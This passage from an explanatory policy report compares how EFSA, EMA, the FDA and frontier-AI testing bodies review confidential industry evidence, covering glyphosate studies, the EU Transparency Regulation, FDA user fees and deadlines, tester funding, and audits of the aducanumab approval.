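IARC and EFSA had also read different evidence. IARC uses publicly available studies, while EFSA also had full reports of unpublished animal studies that companies had paid for. A review co-written by a Monsanto employee had recently appeared in a journal and covered 14 long-term rodent studies, but IARC's experts said it gave too little data for them to evaluate several of these. IARC also considered studies of complete weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, whereas EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and left the finished products to the member states.

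IARC and the EU assessors interpreted results differently even when they had the same ones. IARC gave weight to signs that tumours became more common as the dose rose. The EU assessors put more weight on whether any single dosed group differed clearly from the undosed group, and on how often such tumours had appeared in earlier experiments. Publishing the reports would let other scientists take part in that argument, though it could not settle it.

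### Copied text and a petition

A member state writes the first draft of the EU assessment for each pesticide ingredient. Germany did this for glyphosate, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the health chapters. In 2017 newspapers reported that parts of the draft matched the companies' application. Members of the European Parliament commissioned a comparison from Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group. In January 2019 the two reported that the BfR had copied about half of the text in its chapters on published health studies.

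The BfR replied that assessors commonly keep an applicant's wording once they have checked it and agree with it. This practice is fairly harmless for a description of how a laboratory fed its rats, but harder to defend for a judgement that an independent study is unreliable, because readers cannot tell whether the BfR reached that judgement itself. Part of what appeared to be an independent assessment was the company's own, although the copying does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

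Meanwhile, more than a million people had signed a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer. They wanted a ban on glyphosate, targets for cutting pesticide use, and approvals based only on published studies that public authorities had commissioned. In December 2017 the Commission declined to propose a ban and kept the principle that companies pay for safety studies, but it promised a law to open the studies to the public. That same month, the EU renewed glyphosate's licence for five years, as noted in Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*.

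### Why emissions law overrode commercial secrecy

Two requests for glyphosate studies had already led to court cases. In 2014 Anthony Tweedale had asked EFSA for two "key studies" behind glyphosate's acceptable daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament had asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of 12 unpublished cancer studies (Burchi, 2019, *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information Related to Glyphosate*). EFSA refused both requests, citing the companies' commercial interests.

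Someone who asks for a medicine's trial report has to show why the public interest outweighs the harm to the company's commercial interests. Regulation 1367/2006, an EU law on environmental information, removes that burden for information that "relates to emissions into the environment". The public interest in releasing such information automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests, unless the information is about investigations, as De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains.

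EFSA argued that a laboratory study of rats was not information about emissions. The General Court (2019) disagreed and annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. It reasoned that farmers spray pesticides on fields, so their release into the environment is foreseeable. According to the Court's press release, which appears in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019), the public has an interest in knowing what emissions consist of and in understanding how they could affect the environment. Studies of what glyphosate does to living things help the public understand these effects, so they count as information about emissions.

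The Court therefore did not have to weigh the companies' losses against the public's interest. In the PTC case on medicines, the company lost because it had not explained the harm in time, but a better explanation would not have helped the glyphosate companies.

Greenpeace's food policy director, Franziska Achterberg, told EUbusiness it was shocking that EFSA had needed a court to remind it of its job to defend public health. But the judgments depended on glyphosate being released into the environment, so a request for a sweetener's safety studies might still have failed. People also had to know what to ask for, and Tweedale had waited more than four years.

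### Notifying studies before they finish

The European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Transparency Regulation, three months after the judgments. It took effect on 27 March 2021, according to *The European Transparency Regulation*, an overview by the French food safety agency ANSES. The regulation covers sweeteners as well as pesticides and requires EFSA to publish studies without waiting for a request.

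The Regulation also created a database of studies that companies have begun. A company that commissions a study to support an application must promptly tell EFSA the study's title, scope, laboratory, and expected start and finish dates. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the study and name the company that commissioned it.

Suppose a company orders two long-term rat studies of a new pesticide from two EU laboratories. The first finds tumours, the second doesn't, and the company submits only the second. When EFSA compares the application with its database, it sees that a study is missing, even if the company never mentioned it, because the laboratory also notified EFSA. The company must then submit the study or give a valid reason for leaving it out. Under the old system, EFSA might never have known that the study existed.

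Without a valid reason, the company faces a delay.

| What EFSA finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| The application uses a study that nobody notified | The application is invalid. The company may notify the study and reapply, but EFSA waits six months before checking the new application. |
| The application leaves out a notified study | The application is invalid. The company may reapply with the study, and EFSA again waits six months. |
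| EFSA notices during its assessment that a notified study is missing or incomplete | EFSA's deadline stops running until six months after the company supplies all the data. |

The database has gaps. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify studies only where an agreement with their country provides for it, so EFSA often has to rely on the company alone to report them. A company might also argue that it need not notify a study because it ran the study for another country's regulator and not to support an EU application. In 2023 the researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén looked at 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had submitted in the United States. The companies had not disclosed nine of them to the EU authorities, including one on a form of glyphosate.

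A title and scope also reveal less than a trial protocol, because they can show that a study is missing but not that a company changed its main analysis after seeing the results. The rules are stricter for renewing an approval. The company must describe how it will carry out the planned studies, and EFSA asks the public to comment on the design before advising the company.

EFSA publishes a notice only after it has received a matching application and decided which parts of the studies are confidential. If a company drops a product after a bad result and never applies, EFSA's record of the study stays unpublished. The designers of an AI test register would also have to choose when to publish its entries.

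### Publishing the file early

Once EFSA accepts a company's application as valid, it must promptly publish the non-confidential version of the application, including the supporting studies. Anyone may search, download and print the files, but must first agree to respect intellectual property and the rules that protect companies' investment in their data.

Under the general rules, a company may ask EFSA to keep only four kinds of information confidential:

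- how it makes the product, except for details that matter for safety
- its commercial links with producers or importers
- its sources of supply, market shares and business strategy
- the exact quantities of the product's ingredients, except where they matter for safety

Laws on particular products add a few items to the general list of information that a company may ask to keep confidential. The company must also show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Toxicity results are not on the general list, so a company cannot use that list to keep a rat study confidential merely by proving that publication would reduce its sales. EFSA normally withholds the names of people who carry out tests on vertebrate animals.

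EFSA may disclose even an item on the list in an emergency, and must do so if the item forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

EFSA has ten weeks to decide on a confidentiality request. If it plans to reject part of the request, the company has two weeks to object or withdraw its application. The company can then ask EFSA to reconsider, and after that go to court. If the company withdraws its application before the decision is final, the disputed information stays secret. The older rights of access still apply, so a person who wants a redacted passage about a pesticide can argue that it relates to emissions into the environment.

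Early publication gives outsiders a chance to affect the assessment. EFSA must ask the public whether other relevant studies exist, and it may extend its deadline by up to seven weeks to consider the replies. This partly answers the complaint that EFSA relies mainly on industry studies, because a university researcher can point out a result the company left out.

The Commission may also ask EFSA to commission publicly funded verification studies when there is serious controversy or the results conflict. This is the closest the Regulation comes to the petitioners' demand for publicly commissioned research, but the power is meant for exceptional cases. The European Union defends company-funded testing by arguing that authorities would otherwise have to prove a product unsafe before they could ban it. That is a good reason to make companies pay for the tests, but it is less clear why they should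 also choose the laboratory.

### Delays since 2021

In its annual report for 2025, EFSA (2026) counted 518 confidentiality decisions, about as many as the year before. It credits extra staff and a new way of working, introduced from 2023, with stabilising the process. The total does not show how often EFSA agreed with the companies.

EFSA also has national authorities audit some of the submitted studies to check whether the laboratories followed good laboratory practice, the rules for running and recording safety tests. The authorities had finished 17 audits by the end of 2025, and in one they could not confirm the laboratory's claim that it had followed the rules.

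The main complaint about EFSA is that it is slow. Its executive director, Kriz (2026), reported in *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* that the average time from start to finish for selected types of product was 767 days in 2025, down from 815 in 2024, according to preliminary figures. EFSA wants to cut the time by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027. The report shows that pesticides are the biggest problem.

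| EFSA's assessments in 2025 | Pesticides | Other product applications |
|---|---|---|
| Questions closed | 58 | 300 |
| Finished on time | 69% | 92% |
| Questions still open | 345 | 698 |

At that rate, EFSA would need about six years to clear the pesticide questions, even if no new ones arrived. The percentages also make EFSA look faster than it is, because its deadlines pause while it waits for a company to supply missing data.

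Industry partly blames the new rules. FEFANA's *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (May 2025) said that the Regulation's procedures had significantly increased companies' administrative burden and costs. Euroseeds' *Industry letter to EC on urgent action for efficient risk assessment* (November 2025) sought changes to the Regulation to reduce the burden. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get 'faster and smarter'* (2025), EFSA accepts that it must work faster but mainly blames poor applications and a shortage of pesticide assessors, both at EFSA and in the member states.

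The figures fit EFSA's explanation better, because pesticides and other products go through much the same transparency steps but differ widely in how often their assessments finish on time. The steps do add work, and a company that forgets to notify a study loses at least six months, but relaxing the Regulation would not fix the shortage of pesticide assessors.

EFSA's management board also insisted in March 2026 that faster work must not mean lower scientific standards, according to the meeting's minutes (EFSA, 2026). The June minutes show that the board still wanted EFSA's work to be more timely, especially on pesticides (EFSA, 2026). The planned remedies include more advice to companies before they apply, stricter control of dossier quality and fewer repeated pauses.

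EFSA has not won over its critics through openness either. In its 2025 survey, 70% of all respondents were satisfied with its risk assessments, compared with 52% of the group that includes consumer organisations, campaigners and academics.

The Commission is evaluating EFSA's performance from 2017 to 2024. The public consultation drew 188 responses, 59 from industry, and the evaluation was due by 28 March 2026, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025). In a note that the Council of the European Union published in November 2025, the Commission said the work was still under way and would consider how to simplify procedures while keeping a high level of protection. The Commission does not appear to have published the evaluation yet.

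### The 2023 renewal and a retracted review

The companies that sell glyphosate applied for another renewal in December 2019, too early for the new rules to cover their application. In July 2023 EFSA said it had found no critical area of concern, its term for a problem that affects every proposed use. But it lacked the data to finish assessing the risk to consumers from food, and it found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. The member states twice did not reach the required majority for or against renewal. In November the Commission itself renewed the approval until December 2033.

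Two years later the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that found no evidence that Roundup harmed people. The review was one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, according to ScienceAlert's *Retracted*, and a court case had revealed in 2017 that Monsanto employees were involved in ghostwriting it.

In the retraction notice, quoted by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the review was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies available at the time. The journal also said that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto (Nestle 2026).

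For 25 years, scientists relied on a review whose real authors they did not know, and most of them could not check it against Monsanto's studies. This does not show that the studies were wrong. EU assessors had full reports of companies' studies, so they did not need the review to learn the results. Its retraction is therefore weak evidence against the 2023 renewal, but a good argument for publishing the studies.

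The US Environmental Protection Agency said its updated glyphosate assessment would not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that glyphosate is safe when used as directed. In a July 2026 guest editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a large group of scientists called for the journal to reverse the retraction.

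## Who does the confidential review and who pays for it

A confidential dossier protects patients only if a competent reviewer reads it. In the oseltamivir case, EMA did not have all the full trial reports. How well a regulator reviews a dossier depends on the data it asks for, the reviewers it employs and the time it gives them. Drug companies now pay for most of this review in the United States and Europe. Critics worry that a regulator will approve drugs too readily if it depends on companies' money and works to deadlines it negotiated with them.

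### Rerunning the company's analyses

The FDA normally receives patient-level data with a new drug application, in standard electronic files. Its statisticians can repeat the main calculations, then check whether the result holds when they treat missing patient data differently or follow another version of the analysis plan. The result for deramiocel, the Duchenne cell therapy, did not hold. A reviewer with only the company's report could have objected to the late change to the analysis plan, but would have had to ask the company to redo the analysis.

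According to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, EMA's assessors work mainly from clinical summaries and study reports, and any individual patient data tend to arrive as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse. EU law already lets them request the electronic data, but an assessor who doubts a result usually sends the company a question, and the company's own statisticians calculate the answer.

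In July 2022 EMA launched a pilot to see what its assessors could do themselves with electronic patient-level data, which companies volunteered to send with their applications. EMA (2022) told the companies to expect fewer complex questions, shorter pauses in the assessment and earlier authorisation. Analysts used the data to check how well a medicine worked and how safe it was, to model how the body handled it, and to choose which hospitals to inspect. National regulators did some of the analyses and a contractor did others.

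EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* gives the first results, which cover five applications up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for the assessment, such as a better understanding of the dossier or fewer questions to the company, and 93% saw some for choosing inspection sites. Participants thought detailed reanalysis most useful for complex applications and for medicines whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. EMA therefore proposed simple checks for every dossier and deeper analysis for selected ones.

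These are opinions from people who chose to take part, and they do not show how often a reanalysis caught a mistake. A company with something to hide would also be unlikely to volunteer. The pilot's findings about skills are more reliable. European regulators needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in drug modelling, and few of their staff knew the standard data formats well. However, participants reported no sign that the extra work had impaired their assessments.

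The pilot has stayed small. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, listed ten applications, two of them for biosimilars. The number had reached 13 by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026), and the group's co-chairs called the pilot successful. EMA had planned a final report for late 2025 and a follow-up for late 2026, but neither appears to be public yet. The European Commission has proposed legislation under which companies would routinely submit such data with new applications. Psarelli expected it to take effect in 2028 or later.

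Even then, outsiders would not automatically see the data. EMA (2024) told companies that in the pilot it refuses access while an assessment is under way, then considers requests one by one and anonymises records before releasing them. The public would have to rely on more capable reviewers instead of checking the data itself.

### Money for deadlines

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Companies wanted faster decisions and the FDA wanted more reviewers. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Under the act, companies pay user fees that fund the review of their products, and the FDA commits to deadlines.

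For most novel drugs, the FDA now aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months of an initial 60-day check, or within six months if the drug has priority. Rejections count toward this goal as much as approvals do, so the law rewards the FDA for deciding quickly but not, at least formally, for approving drugs.

A company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application with clinical data in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fee is due on submission, whatever the FDA later decides. The company also pays an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each approved product, up to five per application. Applications for rare disease drugs are generally exempt from the application fee, and a small business can have the fee waived for its first application.

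The annual fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve more drugs, even though only approved products owe them. The law sets a total for the FDA to raise, adjusting the previous year's figure for inflation, workload and other costs, and 80% of that total must come from annual fees. For 2025 the total was $1.479 billion, so annual fees had to bring in about $1.183 billion. If 2,900 products owed the fee, it would be about $408,000 per product. If the FDA approved another 100, the fee would fall to about $394,000 and the agency would collect the same amount.

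The FDA's overall dependence on fees is a bigger concern. *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that the FDA spent $1.360 billion from fees and $399 million from Congress on drug review that year, so companies paid for about 77% of the work. Across the whole agency, which also regulates food, the share is a little under half. The law requires the FDA to keep spending some public money on drug review, but the minimum is its 1997 spending adjusted for inflation, which was only $288 million in 2025.

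EMA depends on fees even more. According to its provisional accounts, fees provided 91.4% of its revenue in 2025, or about €540 million, while the EU contributed 8.3%. EMA spent €235 million on evaluating medicines, a budget line that mainly pays the national authorities whose staff write the assessments. Those authorities therefore depend partly on the same fees.

### Do deadlines weaken review?

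Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They reasoned that reviewers facing a deadline might settle doubts too quickly. If so, drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times.

Carpenter's team found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

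FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant once they corrected those errors. Carpenter's team revised its data but stood by the main finding. In 2012 he and other colleagues published a fuller analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems.

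A separate team, Downing and colleagues (2017), found a similar result for later drugs in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. They followed 222 medicines for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them, the FDA issued a safety alert, added a boxed warning or withdrew the drug. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among medicines approved close to a deadline.

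But the same study found fewer than half as many events among medicines that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that speed alone did not cause the harm. More likely, the FDA approves straightforward drugs early, while difficult ones take until the deadline and would have caused more problems anyway. Researchers can adjust for the type of drug and disease, but they cannot fully measure how worried the reviewers were.

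*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by looking at dates unrelated to a drug's difficulty. Approvals surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and the drugs approved then had more reports of serious side effects. The surges appeared in several countries, so the American fee law is not their only cause. These findings suggest that reviewers rush when they want to finish pending work, whoever pays them.

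These studies make it likely that time pressure does some damage, though how much is unclear. They offer much less support for the claim that fees buy favourable decisions. Of the applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA approved 76% of the priority ones and 68% of the standard ones at the first attempt, according to its preliminary figures. An agency that sends back about a quarter to a third of applications is not simply selling approvals, although we cannot tell from these figures whether it should have sent back more.

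### Speed against dependence

Supporters of fees credit them with speeding up drug approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, says the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also says that about 70% of new medicines now reach the United States first, whereas in 1992 about 70% were approved elsewhere first.

Earlier approval can save lives. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was at most 56,000 years. The loss estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, where most of the problems in Downing's study arose.

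The benefits of the companies' fees may come more from the extra staff than from the source of the money. In 2003 Carpenter and colleagues compared approval times with the FDA's staffing over more than two decades and found that the size of the staff mattered more than who funded it. Congress could probably have achieved much of the same speed by paying for staff with taxes, but it had not done so before 1992, and replacing the fees today would cost well over a billion dollars a year.

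The strongest argument against fees is that they shape the FDA's priorities. For the law's first ten years, the FDA could spend fees on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring them after approval. Later renewals loosened this rule. The FDA also negotiates each five-year agreement with companies, which gives them a say in the agency's goals that patients and researchers lack.

The latest negotiations took 127 sessions (Orelli, 2026, in *BIO 2026*). At the closing session on 15 May, eight FDA officials met 14 industry representatives, some from Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026). The FDA consulted consumer groups separately. At their sixth meeting, in April, it presented an agreement that was already largely settled, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). None of the main changes listed in Arnold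 & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) concerns such access.

### The 2025 cuts and the next renewal

Fees did not protect the FDA from the government's staff cuts. In spring 2025 the health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers rely on the people who run meetings, computers and document systems.

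Drug review still had the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure probably overstates how many remained at the end, because it is an average over the year and counts someone who left in April as about half a post. The FDA's drug centre had money for four more reviewers to handle a growing workload but had hired only one by the end of the year.

Meanwhile, the unspent fees that the FDA carried forward rose from $297 million to $414 million. Payroll costs paid from fees rose by about $54 million, and RAPS reported that industry negotiators asked the agency in February 2026 to explain the increase. Something other than a shortage of fee income evidently stopped the FDA from hiring.

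The law authorising the fees expires on 30 September 2027. The proposed agreement would run for the following five years. Its main changes to deadlines and fees are:

- the FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found when it inspects a factory
- outside assessors would study why applications fail at the first attempt and why deadlines slip
- an application fee would fall by half if the dossier included an early trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027
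- companies would pay a new fee to extend some rare disease drugs to common diseases

The extension would ease time pressure when the problem is with factories, but not when there are doubts about the clinical evidence. The fee discount replaced an earlier idea of charging companies $10 million for running first human trials abroad, according to BioCentury (2026). The discount shows that the government can use the fee system for aims unrelated to review.

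The FDA held a public meeting in September 2026 and took comments until 16 October. The agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has criticised user fees, and Grace Graham, a deputy FDA commissioner, echoed him in calling for reform, according to Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*. But RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reported that a senior FDA official did not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal. If Congress did not renew the fees in time, the FDA could spend its reserves for a while but would then have to cut most of its review staff or find public money.

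### Who reviews frontier AI

The bodies that examine frontier AI models don't charge developers, so they avoid the FDA's dependence on fees. But they have to compete for public money every year, and the sums are small.

CAISSI, the US testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The FDA charges almost as much for two drug applications. The centre has lost staff and has stopped publishing its reports on models. It also has no permanent head. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs the centre as well.

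The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, is the best funded of the three. In 2025 it gave its budget as £66 million a year and said it had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission said the same year that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle industrial policy, research and other parts of the AI Act. Only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety, and no separate budget for that unit appears to be public. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing dangerous capabilities.

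| Body | Staff | Yearly money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | 5,153 full-time equivalents (2025) | $1.76 billion | Companies 77%, taxpayers 23% |
| EMA | About 980, plus national assessors (end of 2025) | €590 million | Companies 91%, mostly taxpayers for the rest |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million | Taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, only some in the safety unit (2025) | Unclear for the safety unit | Taxpayers |
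| CAISSI | Unclear | $10 million | Taxpayers |

The drug agencies need more people because they review many more products. But the few dozen specialists who review AI models have to keep up with models that change every few months, and the developers compete to hire them. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

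Governments can still recruit good people. The UK institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom presumably wanted the public role more than the money. In 2016 Congress partly addressed the FDA's pay problem by letting it pay scientists well above the normal federal scale. The fees it collects include a few million dollars a year for hiring and keeping skilled staff.

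The gap in computing power is even wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At that rate, CAISI's annual allocation would last less than 18 hours. The UK institute has priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 advanced AI chips and also serves other researchers. The AI company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at one site in 2025.

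Testing a model takes far less computing power than building one, so testers do not need to match these figures. They often send their tasks over the internet to the developer's machines. This saves money, but it lets the developer control how many attempts testers can make and which version they test. A drug reviewer who has the patient-level data can rerun an analysis without asking the company again, but an AI tester needs the developer's cooperation for every new run unless the government holds a copy of the model.

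## How regulators are audited

More money and staff help a regulator review a confidential dossier, but outsiders still can't tell whether the review was done properly. An independent auditor can read the dossier without making it public, compare what officials did with what their own rules required, and publish any discrepancies without revealing the company's secrets. The public still has to trust the auditor, but the auditor did not make the decision and has less reason to defend it.

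### Who may look

| Body | What it may see | What it may publish | Science or procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Their own department's records; company documents by subpoena | Reports, without legally protected secrets | Mostly procedure |
| National audit offices | Records of the public bodies they audit | Reports, with similar limits | Mostly performance and procedure |
| Legislative inquiries | What a committee can get by request or subpoena, including trade secrets | Almost anything the committee chooses | Either, though few of the staff are scientists |
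| European Ombudsman | Files of EU bodies, including confidential ones | Findings, but not the confidential content | Procedure |
| Courts | The records behind a disputed decision, in private if necessary | Judgments, with secrets removed | Mostly whether the decision was lawful and reasonable |

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US government departments. They report to both Congress and the head of the department, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles them to the department's records. That right does not extend to other agencies. In June 2026 the Postal Service refused to let the Commerce Department's inspector general observe postal workers who were helping with a trial census, according to Commerce OIG's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026).

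The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has wider reach and can sue for records, but agencies may still resist. The GAO spent 18 months examining how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled government data. Bracken (2026) reported in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage at all. The GAO could not establish whether the public's data had been safe.

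Britain's National Audit Office has a similar right to departments' documents, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of government policy. It can examine whether a testing programme works and is worth the money, but not whether testing is the right policy.

Courts have the strongest power to compel answers, and in secrecy cases judges can read the disputed pages in private, but they are reluctant to overrule scientists. American judges mainly ask whether the FDA's decision was reasonable given the evidence in its files, and EU judges look for manifest errors. Few people can bring such a challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case against the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who sued had not shown that the rules injured them. Courts check rejections more readily than approvals because a company can sue over a rejection, but an outside scientist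 who thinks the FDA approved a useless drug usually cannot sue.

### An audit of 24 approvals

After the FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 without its advisers' support, people argued about whether the case was typical, which was hard to tell from outside the agency. Ivan Troy told Federal News Network that his office's subsequent audit set out to learn whether aducanumab was the norm for accelerated approval or an outlier.

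HHS OIG is the inspector general's office at the health department, which includes the FDA. In its announcement of the work, *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, it said it would check whether the FDA had complied with its own policies, but not whether the approvals were scientifically appropriate.

HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 of 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval since 1992. The auditors chose ten, including aducanumab, because people they interviewed had called those approvals concerning. They drew the other 14, half of them cancer drugs, at random from the remaining 268.

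For each drug, the auditors asked the FDA for its administrative file, which is supposed to document the basis of every decision. A typical file held the approval letter, reviews by doctors, statisticians and chemists, internal memos, and minutes of meetings with the company. They also read the papers of any advisory committee. They looked for departures from the original analysis plan, disagreements among reviewers or with advisers, and gaps in the record of meetings.

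They had no such concerns about 21 of the 24 drugs. The other three were aducanumab, the Duchenne drug eteplirsen, and hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC), a drug to prevent premature birth. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had relied on analyses outside the company's original plan. It approved all three after its own reviewers had raised serious doubts, although the HPC reviewers eventually changed their minds.

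The eteplirsen file shows how much an internal record can contain. Sarepta hoped to win approval for the drug by showing that patients moved better. The FDA thought this unworkable and steered the company towards measuring dystrophin, the muscle protein that the patients lack. Its reviewers then found the increase in dystrophin too small to predict a benefit. When Janet Woodcock, as head of the drug centre, overruled them, a senior official filed a formal dispute. Memos in the file record complaints that Woodcock had become unusually involved and had made clear that she intended to approve the drug whatever the reviewers concluded. The FDA commissioner upheld her decision and found her involvement appropriate.

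The sample also contained three later Duchenne drugs, which the FDA approved between 2019 and 2021 based on similar effects on dystrophin. The clinical reviewer of one saw no clear evidence that the effect met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Someone reading only one approval package could miss how a single disputed decision had lowered the standard for later drugs. Yet the auditors counted these three drugs among the 21 without concerns, so their test was fairly narrow. The 21 also include mafenide acetate, a 1998 antibacterial that, according to an appendix, an advisory committee did not support.

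Like the famous reanalyses, the three problem drugs can't be used to estimate an error rate, because all three were among the ten that the auditors picked deliberately. None of the 14 drugs picked at random had similar problems, which is mildly reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If one in ten of the other 268 approvals had such problems, a random sample of 14 would include none of them more than a fifth of the time.

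The first of the auditors' two recommendations was that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that Congress created in 2022, must advise on a drug. Such cases might include a split among reviewers or a switch to an unplanned analysis. The FDA refused. It said that bringing in leaders from other centres would waste scarce resources, and that officials who had advised on a drug might be unable to hear a later appeal over its withdrawal. It was willing to have leaders of the centre concerned advise instead. But in the aducanumab and eteplirsen cases, this would have added little, because the drug centre's leaders were the ones who favoured approval.

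Second, the auditors recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies. The FDA agreed but said it had already updated its procedures. On 18 May 2026 the inspector general closed both recommendations, the first as unimplemented and the second as implemented, according to HHS OIG's page on the audit.

### What Congress found outside the file

The inspector general also found that the aducanumab file was incomplete. It documented 13 meetings between the FDA and Biogen, five of them between July 2019 and July 2020, when they were studying the failed trials together. Congressional staff had already counted at least 40 meetings in the same period.

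*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) describes an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce into the approval of aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm). Committee staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen, including emails, board papers and marketing plans. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the two in one year. Nobody had kept a formal record of 66 of these, and the FDA admitted that it did not know the total number of meetings.

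The committees could also publish much of what they found. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution largely protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work. The committees quoted Biogen's confidential plans, which an inspector general would normally have to leave out of a public report.

Some of the documents show how the FDA and Biogen wrote their joint briefing document. The FDA had previously used this format only for cancer drugs, when there was broad agreement about the evidence. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's own section. The final version includes this change, so committee members could have mistaken part of the FDA's argument for Biogen's.

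Other documents show why the FDA switched late to accelerated approval for aducanumab. For nine months, the agency had considered the drug for ordinary approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal expert council gave unfavourable feedback, and three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would use the accelerated route.

The FDA then proposed a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Biogen's staff privately worried that the broad label would damage the company's credibility, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". The FDA's file would not necessarily contain these doubts, and only an investigator with access to both the company's and the regulator's records could compare them.

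In spring 2021, after complaints from Public Citizen, the FDA investigated its own contacts with Biogen. It found them appropriate overall but concluded that the joint document had been a mistake, given how sharply its own offices disagreed. Congress made the review public. Fortune (2022) reported that the FDA replied to the committees' report by saying that talking to companies often was part of its job, and that Biogen stood by the integrity of its actions.

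The FDA has a point, since a count of meetings does not show that anyone behaved improperly. The editing of the briefing document is stronger evidence, because it affected what independent advisers read. Congressional staff showed that the process was irregular, but they did not rerun the trials' statistics, so they left open whether aducanumab worked.

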